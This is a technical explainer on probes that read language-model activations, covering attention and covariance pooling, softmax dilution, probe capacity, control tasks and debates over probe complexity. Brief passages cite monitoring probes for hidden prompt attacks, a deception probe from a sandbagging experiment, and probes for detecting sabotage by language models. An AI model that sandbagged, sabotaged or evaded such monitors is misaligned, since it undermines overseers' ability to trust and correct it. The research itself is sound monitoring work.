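Raffel and Ellis (2015), in *Feed-Forward Networks with Attention Can Solve Some Long-Term Memory Problems*, compared attention pooling with a plain mean. One of their tasks was to add up two marked numbers in a long list. They trained whole networks rather than probes, and every network had a nonlinear layer before the pooling step, which could use the markers to filter out the other numbers before they were averaged. With lists of about 10,000 entries, both methods solved the task, but the mean needed 17 rounds of training and attention needed 3. When the lists varied from 50 to 10,000 entries, attention reached 99.9% accuracy and the mean 77.4%. This is likely because the mean divides the marked numbers' contribution by the length of the list, whereas attention divides it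 by the total weight, most of which can be on the marked entries.

Raffel and Ellis also acknowledge that their method, like the plain mean, ignores the order of the vectors, so their network could not tell the sequence X, Y from Y, X.

### The model's share and the probe's share

In the film example, the model put topic and opinion into the same vector, which can be difficult. In "the seats were awful but the rest was superb", the model would have to work out from context what "superb" describes to set A to 1. The probe then only had to pick out the tokens about the film and read their opinion.

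A good score from the attention probe would therefore support the claim that the model links an opinion to its subject, but not the claim that it forms a verdict on the film. If each token vector had a coordinate for "praise of the film", a linear probe on the mean would have found it. If the model had gathered the verdict at the end of the text, a linear probe on the last token could have found it there. If both linear probes failed and the attention probe succeeded, that would suggest that the attention probe formed the verdict itself.

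It is easy to underrate how much an attention probe itself computes, because its formula contains only weighted sums and a softmax. In the film example, the probe gives each token a contribution of e^(5A) × B before normalisation. No linear probe can compute this product of two properties, and describing an attention probe as "a linear probe with learned pooling" leaves out the multiplication. In the mixed-review example, the two heads also combined evidence from different tokens.

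A probe may benefit from combining information across tokens. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) note in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that a single token's vector holds context from earlier tokens, but in a compressed and filtered form, and that pooling can recover a signal that no single position keeps. A probe that reads only one position can therefore understate how much information the model holds.

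Zeng and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions about images, then asked the same questions with a caption in place of each image. A last-token probe predicted whether the answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.853 for captions and 0.819 for images. With an attention probe, the gap shrank from 3.31 points to 1.25, so a good part of it seems to have come from which token positions the probe used, rather than from the model's vectors holding less information about correctness when it was given images. The comparison is loose because the model also gave different answers in the two conditions, which changed the labels.

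Zeng and colleagues stress that pooling can only recombine vectors the model computed to answer the question, not to make the prediction. The method their paper is named after trains a copy of one of the model's layers for the prediction task. This may well make a better predictor, but it reads vectors that the original model did not compute.

### Dilution under softmax

Attention weakens the dilution that troubles the mean in long texts, without removing it. Suppose that one token's logit is 5 above all the others, which are equal. Its weight is

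α = e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1), where e⁵ ≈ 148

A high-scoring token that gets half the weight in a text of 150 tokens gets about 1.5% in a text of 10,000 and about 0.015% in a text of a million. Its share falls because there are so many other tokens, even though each gets very little weight.

In the earlier example of one token scoring +10 among others scoring −0.1, the plain mean fell to zero at 101 tokens. If the high-scoring token has a logit lead of 5, the attention-pooled score falls to zero at about 14,800 tokens. The probe can therefore handle inputs roughly 148 times longer, which helps greatly with emails but little with a million tokens of computer code.

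Veličković and colleagues proved that this is a general property of softmax. If the largest and smallest logits in a text of n tokens differ by at most δ, every weight lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n, so all the weights shrink in proportion to 1/n as the text grows. They also measured the spread between the largest and smallest logits in two language models reading a file of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged 5.69 across the attention heads of Gemma 2B and 5.82 across those of Gemma 7B. A head with a spread of 5.69 can give any one token at most about 7% of the weight in such a file. Heads varied widely, though, and the largest spread in Gemma 2B, 14.78, was large enough for a sharp focus.

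Those figures describe the models' own heads, and a probe can learn a longer query vector. In a text of n tokens, the lead needed to get half the weight is ln(n − 1), which rises slowly, from 5 at 150 tokens to 9.2 at 10,000 and 13.8 at a million. But training on short texts does little to push the probe toward such a large lead. A lead of 10 already gets 99.6% of the weight in a text of 100 tokens, so a larger one would hardly reduce the training loss. In a text of a million tokens, the same lead gets about 2%.

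Kramár and colleagues' results fit this account. Their attention probe missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long prompts when they trained it on short prompts, and 1.3% when they included long prompts in training. The architecture can evidently handle long prompts, though including them made training 22 times as expensive.

They also tried to remove dilution by changing the formula. Their MultiMax probe drops the weights and takes each head's highest value score:

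score = Σ_h max over t of (v_h · y_t)

This rule brings back the false alarms of maximum pooling. A probe trained with softmax and then switched to this rule caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

A compromise is to compute an attention-weighted mean over each rolling window of ten tokens and take the maximum. Because the weights are normalised within each window, they don't depend on the length of the whole text. A token whose logit is 5 higher than the others in its window gets 94% of the weight there, whether the text has a hundred tokens or a million. However, if all ten tokens in a window have low logits, they still share the full weight between them. The query can therefore only rank tokens against their neighbours, and can't give a whole irrelevant passage a low weight.

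### Where the design came from

Attention first became widely used in machine translation, where the weights changed with each word the system produced. In 2015, Raffel and Ellis removed that dependence by computing each position's weight from its own vector, which reduced a whole sequence to one weighted average. They described the plain mean as an extreme oversimplification of the same idea.

*End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2017) applied attention pooling to short spans of text. The system decided which expressions in a document refer to the same thing, such as "the company" and "it". For each span of up to ten words, a small network scored every word, softmax turned the scores into weights within the span, and the system took the weighted sum of the word vectors. The scores came from vectors that included context, but the summed vectors did not, so context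 affected the sum only through the weights. The system joined this sum to the context vectors of the span's first and last words. Removing the attention step lowered the system's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false links, by 1.3 points.

Lee and colleagues trained the whole system together, so their work was not probing. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) reused the pooling step for "edge probing", which tests frozen vectors for grammatical and semantic relations between spans. It pooled only within each span, so any information the probe had about the rest of the sentence had to come from the model's vectors.

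Pooling with several heads also predates language-model probes. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding (2017)* used 30 sets of weights per sentence and added a penalty during training to keep them from all concentrating on the same words.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used the probe in its present form, with one query vector and one value vector applied to a whole text, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Both Kramár and colleagues and McKenzie and colleagues credit them with it, and EleutherAI knew of no earlier example. Edge probing had already used learned pooling of frozen vectors, but the form with only two vectors and its use on whole texts were new.

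Kantamneni and colleagues used attention pooling to make a fair comparison between probes on a model's ordinary vectors and probes on features from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express each vector as a long list of features, most of them zero. Earlier work had reported that feature probes did slightly better when both kinds of probe used the largest value of each coordinate across tokens. This pooling rule favours the features, because a single coordinate of an ordinary vector usually has no meaning of its own. On 60 datasets, feature probes with this pooling beat last-token probes on ordinary vectors 19.6% of the time. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary vectors could also use attention pooling, so more than half of the features' apparent advantage had come from weak pooling of the ordinary vectors.

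McKenzie and colleagues then used the single-head probe to monitor for high-stakes conversations. EleutherAI added more heads and the position bias, and Kramár and colleagues put the shared MLP before the attention step.

### Covariance pooling

When the query vector is small, we can write the attention probe's score approximately as

score ≈ v · (mean vector) + qᵀ C v + b

Here C is the covariance matrix of the text's token vectors. Its entry for coordinates i and j is the average, over tokens, of the product of their deviations from their means. The entry is positive if the two coordinates tend to be high in the same tokens. In the film example, the entry for A and B is +0.5 in text 1 and −0.5 in text 2. An attention probe with a weak query thus uses the mean plus one combination of covariances.

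Covariance pooling gives the classifier such products directly. Dooms, Wang and Pearce (2026), in Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*, developed it for models that read DNA. They give the example of a protein that binds to an RNA molecule only if a certain sequence lies exactly in a loop of the molecule. A molecule with the sequence in one place and the loop in another has the same average vector as one where they coincide. They therefore average products of coordinates:

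C = (h₁h₁ᵀ + … + h_n h_nᵀ) / n

For the two film reviews this gives

Text 1: [0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 1]

Text 2: [0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. A linear classifier can now tell them apart by the entry for A × B.

For vectors of 4,096 numbers the matrix would have 16.8 million entries. Dooms and colleagues first compress each token vector in two ways, with learned tables L and R of d × k weights, and average the products of the results:

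M = [(Lᵀh₁)(Rᵀh₁)ᵀ + … + (Lᵀh_n)(Rᵀh_n)ᵀ] / n

With k = 64, M has 4,096 entries. Researchers can train L and R together with the classifier, or without labels by requiring that the full matrix can be reconstructed well from M. The second option helps when labels are scarce. Dooms and colleagues admit that the method's name is slightly inaccurate, because they don't subtract the mean, and they consider "second-order pooling" more exact. They found that subtracting the mean brought no improvement.

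A linear classifier on M computes a weighted sum of averaged products. This is the same as giving each token a quadratic score and then averaging the scores, so covariance pooling is closely related to the mean-pooled MLP that computed A × B. Like mean pooling, it also dilutes the signal in long texts and loses token order.

Reversing the sign of every vector also leaves all the products unchanged. A text whose tokens are all (0, 1) therefore has the same matrix as one whose tokens are all (0, −1), though the first is pure praise and the second pure criticism. The problem disappears if some other coordinate stays roughly constant across tokens, since its product with B then preserves the average of B. *Telling FIBS (2026)* describes probes for detecting sabotage by language models. Its probe avoids the problem by subtracting the mean before computing covariances and giving the classifier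 the mean as a separate input. It also uses one compression table instead of two.

Goodfire reports that, on a DNA model, covariance pooling explained 52.9% more variance in 39 measurements of genome activity than mean pooling did. It describes the experiments as small-scale checks. Sarfati and colleagues have since used covariance probes, alongside mean and attention probes, on language models to predict whether a model's forecasts will come true.

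It is less clear how much this kind of loss matters for ordinary text. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) studied it in text encoders, the models that turn a text into a single vector for search and comparison, and offered an explanation of why modern encoders work well despite relying on the mean. These encoders usually learn with the averaging step in place, so training can push them towards vectors that lose little when averaged. A language model trained to predict the next token has had no such pressure, so its vectors may lose more when a probe averages them.

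## Probe size, capacity and control tasks

A probe with high capacity, meaning that it can fit many different labellings, can score well even when the model contributes little. Researchers usually describe a probe's size by its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. This number is easy to calculate but is only a loose guide to capacity.

### Counting parameters

For token vectors of d = 4,096 numbers and a yes/no label, the counts are as follows.

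| Probe | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | d + 1 | 4,097 |
| Attention, one head | 2d + 1 | 8,193 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 10d + 21 | 40,981 |
| Attention, eight heads | 16d + 1 | 65,537 |
| MLP, 512 hidden units | 512d + 1,025 | 2,098,177 |
| Self-attention, width 512 | 1,536d + 513 | 6,291,969 |

The self-attention probe has three tables of 512 × 4,096 weights, one each for the 512-number query, key and value it computes for every token. A covariance probe with k = 64 is mid-range, with about 528,000 parameters, nearly all of them in its two compression tables. A linear probe has 4,097 parameters whether it reads the last token or the mean, although that choice can change its accuracy by tens of points.

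Some recent probes are far larger. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) built probes that read 12 to 14 layers of a model. At each layer, an MLP with hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 units transforms every token vector. For each of the 256 outputs, the probe keeps the largest value across tokens, and a linear classifier scores the result. A final linear step combines the scores from all the layers. If token vectors have 4,096 numbers, the MLP for one layer has about 4.9 million parameters, so 14 of them have about 68 million. The probes in the paper ranged from 46 million parameters, for a model with 4 billion, to 86 million, for one with 31 billion. The paper calls them "lightweight", and they are small compared with the models, but even the smallest has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as the linear probe in the table.

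The probes were used to support two claims about reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The first is that a probe can predict from a model's vectors during the prompt and the chain of thought whether the final answer will be harmful or, in mathematics, wrong. The second is that these predictions need pooling across tokens. For harmful answers, the average AUROC over seven models and four kinds of training data was 0.925 with maximum pooling, 0.913 with mean pooling and 0.720 with the last token.

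The mean and last-token probes in this comparison used a Gaussian discriminant classifier, which describes each class by the average and spread of its vectors, while the maximum probe used an MLP. Since the mean and last-token probes used the same classifier, the gap of 0.193 between them is good evidence that pooling helps. The gap of 0.012 between the maximum and mean probes could come from either the pooling rule or the MLP, but it is so small that the MLP's hidden layers probably added little.

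The forecasting claim is harder to assess, because a probe with tens of millions of parameters might evaluate the reasoning itself. The results by layer suggest that the model contributed. In a model with 32 layers, single-layer probes reached an AUROC of about 0.64 at the first layer and 0.95 at the fourteenth, which probe size cannot explain. Even so, the probe may only have detected the kind of request that tends to get a harmful answer, whether or not the model's answer was already determined. In mathematics the large probes did much worse, with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.76 on one set of problems and from 0.31 to 0.76 on another.

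### What extra parameters add

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) reports how the accuracy of probes on frozen image encoders changes with probe size. An image encoder produces one vector for each patch of an image, much as a language model does for each token, so these probes also need pooling.

Many attention probes compute their logits with two learned tables. A query table W_Q transforms a learned vector u, and a key table W_K transforms the vector x of each patch:

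logit = (W_K x) · (W_Q u) = x · (W_Kᵀ W_Q u)

The expression in the last pair of brackets is a single vector of the same length as x, and it is the same for every image, so the probe can learn it directly. The paper's "efficient probe" does this for each head and drops the query and key tables. It keeps the value table W_V, which transforms the patch vectors that each head averages.

The table gives results for one encoder, a medium-sized model called MAE that learned by filling in hidden patches of images. Its vectors have 768 numbers. The task was to sort images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The parameter counts include the final classifier.

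| Probe | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on the encoder's own summary vector | 0.77 million | 67.7% |
| One learned query | 0.77 million | 71.7% |
| One query, with a two-layer network for the logits | 1.36 million | 72.3% |
| One query, with a three-layer network for the logits | 1.95 million | 72.8% |
| Twelve heads, with a key table | 1.95 million | 75.1% |
| Efficient probe, 12 queries | 1.36 million | 75.1% |
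| Efficient probe, 64 queries | 1.4 million | 75.6% |
| Efficient probe, 48 queries and a compressed output | 0.2 million | 70.3% |

The first learned query added 769 parameters to the linear probe's 769,000 and raised accuracy by four points. Adding over a million more parameters to the logit calculation then raised it by about one point. Replacing the key table with 12 query vectors removed some 580,000 parameters and left accuracy unchanged, as expected from the algebra. The smallest probe in the table was more accurate than the linear probe, with roughly a quarter as many parameters. It is smaller because it compresses each image to 96 numbers before the classifier, which needs a separate set of weights for each of the 1,000 classes, but this compression would save almost no parameters with a yes/no label.

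Probes with more parameters or computation were not consistently more accurate. On the MAE encoder, the efficient probe was more accurate than a full transformer block, the standard unit of attention and feed-forward layers, and used less than a tenth of the computation. But on a smaller set of bird photographs, a probe with about seven million more parameters reached 77.8% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for the efficient probe.

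The language-model probes in the table at the start already have the efficient form. If the label is yes/no, the value matrix and the classifier also collapse into one value vector per head. Full query and key matrices would add about 33.6 million parameters to a one-head probe at d = 4,096, but the probe would not be able to fit any additional labellings.

Redundant parameters can still change the result of training. Adding a value table between the plain mean and the linear classifier raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.0%. The table only adds a second linear step, and two linear steps in a row can't compute anything that one can't, so the gain must have come from a difference in training.

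The benefit of attention also depended on the encoder. DINOv2, which learns a summary of the whole image during its own training, gained 0.8 points from the efficient probe, while SimMIM, which learns only to fill in hidden patches, gained 13.6. The choice of probe can therefore change which encoder looks better. MAE scored lower than another encoder, BYOL, with linear probes (67.7% to 74.3%), but slightly higher with the efficient probe (75.6% to 75.1%).

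Within MAE, the efficient probe's gain over the linear probe was larger at earlier layers. It was 7.9 points at layer 12, the last layer, and 23.8 points at layer 6, where accuracy rose from 45.8% to 69.6%. The information needed to classify many of the images was evidently present halfway through the network but spread over the patches, so the probe had to combine more of it there than at the last layer. The efficient probe is therefore a good test of what the encoder is useful for, but a less direct test of what information the encoder has already combined.

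### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Capacity depends on which labellings a probe can produce, and for a linear probe we can count them exactly. There are 2ᴺ ways to give N points a yes/no label. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how many of these a linear classifier can reproduce without error. The points must be in general position, which means that any d of them are linearly independent, or all of them if there are fewer than d. A classifier without a constant can then produce

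C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

labellings. Here "N−1 choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of N − 1, and it is zero if k is larger than N − 1. The constant b acts as one more coordinate that always equals 1, so a linear probe with a constant can produce C(N, d + 1) labellings.

In the earlier example of negation, the vectors for the four phrases ("good", "not bad", "bad" and "not good") have two coordinates. By the formula, a linear probe with a constant can therefore produce C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. It can't produce the other two, which are the correct sentiment labels and their reverse.

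Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Take any labelling of N points that some plane through the origin separates. If such a plane can also pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling leads to two new ones. Otherwise it leads to one. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that double is C(N, d − 1). This gives

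C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

and repeated use of this rule leads to the formula. The underlying geometry is much older. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace it to Jakob Steiner, who proved the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826, and to Ludwig Schläfli, who extended it to any number of dimensions.

If N is no larger than d, the sum counts every subset of N − 1 things, so it equals 2ᴺ⁻¹ and C(N, d) = 2ᴺ. A linear probe can therefore perfectly split 2,000 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions under any labelling, including one decided by coin flips. We can also show this directly, because the probe fits the labels if its weights w make w · h_i equal +1 for every "yes" and −1 for every "no". These are 2,000 equations in 4,096 unknowns, and they always have a solution if the vectors h_i are linearly independent.

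A linear probe with a constant term in 4,096 dimensions can produce every labelling of up to 4,097 points and exactly half the labellings of 8,194. By the formula, the share it can produce drops sharply from about 98.5% for 8,000 points to about 1.2% for 8,400. Cover therefore put the natural capacity of a linear classifier at two random points per weight.

### What this means for small datasets

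A training accuracy of 100% on 2,000 texts is no evidence that the model's vectors contain the property, since the probe could have fitted random labels just as well. Only accuracy on held-out texts can count as evidence. A larger probe can't fit more labellings of the same 2,000 texts, because the linear probe can already fit all of them. The attention probe can also fit them all, since it is a linear probe on the mean when its query vector is zero.

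Pooling makes this situation common. A few thousand sentences can supply a hundred thousand training examples when each word has its own label, but when a label applies to a whole text, each text supplies only one. The deception probe in the sandbagging experiment had 287 training responses, far fewer than the number of coordinates in a token vector.

Real vectors are not always in general position. At the embedding layer, a word has the same vector every time it occurs, and no probe can give two identical vectors different labels. If the vectors lie in a smaller space of r dimensions, r replaces d in the formula. Training may also fail to find a perfect fit that exists, for instance because it penalises the large weights that fit would need.

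Cover also defined a new point as ambiguous if some linear classifiers that fit the training data perfectly label it "yes" and others label it "no". With 2,000 training points in 4,096 dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous, because a linear probe can fit the training data and the new point with either label. The share of ambiguous points falls slowly as training data is added. If the training labels are chosen at random from those a linear classifier can produce, Cover's formula implies that about one new point in nine is still ambiguous when there are ten times as many training points as dimensions.

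Yet linear probes trained on a few thousand texts often do well on held-out ones. This is partly because points of the same class tend to cluster, and training methods tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap between the classes. Cover's analysis included neither tendency. A high held-out score therefore reflects some regularity in the vectors, but the theorem does not establish whether that regularity is the property itself or only the words that usually go with it.

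*Counting Function Theorem for Multi-Layer Networks* (Kowalczyk, 1993) gives the same maximum of two points per weight for networks with hidden layers. By that measure, an MLP with 10 hidden units in 4,096 dimensions could fit random labels on up to about 82,000 points. The result applies to units with binary outputs, and the maximum holds for some arrangements of points, so it gives at most an order-of-magnitude estimate for a ReLU probe on real vectors.

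### How control tasks work

Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe that has memorised the labels will therefore also do well on new sentences containing the same words, and its score on held-out data measures how much it can memorise. Random labels for whole texts can show only what a probe can fit in training, because the label of a new text can't be predicted.

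Their main control task accompanies part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the vector of a word and picks one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They built it in two steps:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 tags at random, independently of every other word. Common tags had a higher chance, so that each tag would be about as frequent as in the real task.
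2. They gave every occurrence of the word that same tag, whatever the context.

In the control task, "bank" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence, and "banks" as a preposition. Grammar and meaning don't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorize its tag. It can only guess on words that never occur in the training sentences, which limits the best possible score.

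Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for finding a word's parent in a dependency tree, a diagram of which word depends on which. In "she reads old books", the parent of "old" is "books". Because the labels are positions in the sentence and sentences differ in length, the control task randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules: its parent is always the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word.

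They then defined selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

High selectivity means that the probe does well on the real task and could not have done nearly as well by memorising a tag for each word. Low selectivity shows that the probe can memorise, but the probe may still have relied on grammatical information in the real task.

Whole texts rarely recur as words do, so researchers have had to adapt control tasks before using them with pooled vectors.

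### Results on ELMo

The experiments used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated for grammar, with 39,832 sentences for training. The vectors came from ELMo, a 2018 language model that passes word embeddings through two layers of a recurrent network, which processes the sentence in both directions. Most of the experiments used vectors from the first layer. The MLP probes had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. For dependency trees, the simplest probe was bilinear, scoring a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of the coordinates of their vectors.

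| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, MLP with two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency, MLP with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency, MLP with two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

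The linear probe and the MLPs were about equally accurate at tagging real parts of speech, but the MLPs learned far more of the random tags. The MLP's 0.1-point advantage on the real tags could easily come from memorising better. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so a linear probe's score on a real task also needs to be compared with its score on random tags.

Individual errors suggest that the MLP combined information that was separate in ELMo's representations. The MLP was better than the linear probe at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", where the annotators had tagged "rental" as an adjective. But it often tagged singular proper nouns ending in -s as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined one sign that the word was a proper noun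 with another that it was plural.

On dependency trees, the MLPs were clearly more accurate than the bilinear probe, by up to 4.9 points. Hewitt and Liang conclude that ELMo's vectors hold some information about syntax that a bilinear probe can't extract. The one-layer MLP's negative selectivity means only that the random rules were easier for it than real syntax. Selectivity depends on the difficulty of both the real task and the control task, so the figures for parts of speech can't be compared with those for dependency trees.

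### Reducing what a probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restricting their probes. The most effective for part-of-speech tagging was to cut the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 12.2 points on the control task.

| Part-of-speech probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
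| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The rank-10 linear probe reduces each vector to 10 weighted sums and scores the 45 tags from them. The MLP with one hidden layer of 10 units does the same, but applies the ReLU to the sums before scoring the tags. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 coordinates, so both probes have about 10,700 parameters, but the MLP learned 80.6% of the random tags and the rank-10 linear probe 64.0%. The MLP also memorised more than the ordinary linear probe, which has about 46,000 parameters. In this experiment, the nonlinear step mattered more for memorisation than the number of parameters.

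Training on less data also raised selectivity for parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang cut the training set to 4,000 sentences and then to 400, reasoning that a probe can learn a general rule from few examples but has to see each word to memorise its random tag. For dependency trees, the smaller sets reduced accuracy on the real task too much to be useful.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked best for dependency trees. With a suitable setting, the one-layer MLP's selectivity rose from −0.7 to 6.2, while its accuracy on the real task fell from 92.3% to 90.5%. But only some settings work, and researchers can't tell which without running the control task.

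Dropout, which sets a random share of a network's inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step, was the most common way to restrict probes at the time. At a rate of 40%, it lowered the MLPs' selectivity on parts of speech, from 4.5 to 4.1 with one layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. It helped the simpler probes, raising the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 and the bilinear probe's from 6.6 to 16.7. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech, though it helped the MLPs somewhat on dependency trees.

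Researchers mostly use dropout and early stopping to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. A small gap doesn't rule out memorisation, because a probe that has memorised each word's tag also does well on test sentences. Selectivity reveals this memorisation, but it doesn't determine how much accuracy on the real task is worth giving up for higher selectivity. Description length avoids that choice by measuring the probe's complexity and its errors together, both in bits.

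### Selectivity and the comparison of layers

Several earlier studies found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which seems to show that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks. They also included a recurrent network with random weights that takes ELMo's word embeddings as input.

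| Vectors | Linear: real task | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real task | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

A linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the word embeddings, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word. Knowing the word helps a great deal with tagging, since most words have one usual part of speech. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore come from word identity rather than from a better representation of grammar.

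An MLP probe on the untrained network scored 97.1% on part-of-speech tagging, slightly above its score on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. But the linear probe got about 76% of the random tags right on the untrained network's vectors and about 65% on the second layer's. Probes on the second layer reached similar accuracy on the real tags even though words were harder to identify from its vectors, so they probably relied more on information ELMo had extracted from context. This evidence is indirect because the control task measures how easily a probe can memorise words, not what it relied on in the real task.

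On dependency trees, the reversal appeared with the MLP but not with the bilinear probe. The MLP's accuracy was three points lower on the second layer than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 1.4 compared with −1.0. The bilinear probe did better on the first layer on both measures, by 5.2 points in accuracy and 0.5 in selectivity.

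## How complex a probe should be

Researchers who recommend different probes are often trying to measure different things. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, sort the advice into four principles:

- The linearity principle: a network has to make information linearly separable for its final layer, so probes should be linear.
- The easy-extraction principle: probing should show how easy the information is to extract, so a probe should be as simple as it can be without losing accuracy.
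- The maximum information principle: probing should measure all the information in the vectors, so a probe should be as complex as it needs to be to extract it.
- The architectural bottleneck principle: probing should measure how much information a part of the model could use, so the probe should have the same form as that part.

### The case for simple probes

The linearity principle comes from Alain and Bengio, and its premise is true of the final layer, which is a linear classifier. The premise is weaker for earlier layers, whose vectors feed into nonlinear attention and feed-forward steps, so the model need not store a property in linear form there. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) give the example of BERT, a 2018 language model that reads a sentence in both directions. Its vectors often represent a word's position in the sentence along a spiral. A linear probe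 can measure only how far a vector lies along a straight line, so it can miss much of this pattern.

The easy-extraction principle assumes that a simple probe can compute little itself, so a good score is mostly due to the vectors. It doesn't need the premise about the final layer. The negation example supports this assumption for tasks that require combining information, but a linear probe can still score well by learning a word list.

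Another argument for simple probes is that if a simple probe can read a property, the property is probably in a form that later parts of the model could read easily too. This is a reason to care about simplicity even when a larger probe is more accurate. But the later parts of the model are not linear, so it is unclear why "simple" should mean "linear".

### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however large. They take the goal of probing to be measuring the mutual information between a label T and a vector R:

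I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the label, which is the average number of bits needed to state it. H(T | R) is the average number still needed by someone who has the vector. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, because that would require the true probability of each label given each vector. A probe provides a bound. Its average cross-entropy on new data equals H(T | R) plus an error that is never negative, so

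I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

For English parts of speech, the labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT's vectors had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The vectors therefore hold at least about 3.38 bits of information about the label. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits would have given a bound of 3.11 bits, and the difference of 0.27 bits would have come from the probe rather than the vectors. Memorising the training labels doesn't help a probe here, because the bound is calculated on new data.

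On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns a task and vectors that encode it. Pimentel and colleagues also object to choosing probes by selectivity, because it penalises memorisation, and memorising facts about particular words is part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang counted the MLP probe's mistakes with names such as "Systems" against it, but Pimentel and colleagues see them as a reason to train a better probe. The two positions may be closer than they seem, since *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels, as a control task does, is equivalent to putting a randomised control on the vectors.

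### Why the vectors hold what the sentence holds

The argument for the most accurate probe has an awkward consequence. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, states that processing can't add information. For any function c,

I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

A model computes its vectors from the sentence, so the vectors can't hold more about the label than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues then assume that no two words in context ever get the same vector. If so, the vectors determine the sentence, and the inequality also applies in the other direction:

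I(T; sentence) ≥ I(T; vectors) ≥ I(T; sentence)

The two quantities must be equal at every layer and for every model that meets the assumption, trained or untrained. A perfect probe would therefore measure how far a sentence determines its parts of speech, which is a fact about the language. It would reveal nothing about the model, and Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion.

They defend the assumption by pointing out that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so a coincidence is infinitely unlikely. This makes the assumption plausible without proving it, because a trained network doesn't pick its vectors at random. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, supply a proof for decoder-only models, the kind that generate text. It has three steps:

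1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last-token vectors is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of weights. Some weights do separate the two prompts, so it can't be zero everywhere.
2. Random starting weights have probability zero of landing in the thin set.
3. Gradient descent can stretch and bend the distribution of possible weights, but a finite number of steps can't flatten it onto the thin set.

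Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same last-token vector. The proof requires smooth activation functions, and rounding the weights to low precision can break the guarantee. The proof applies only to decoder-only models, which excludes BERT. Still, the assumption looks sound for the models that researchers mostly probe today.

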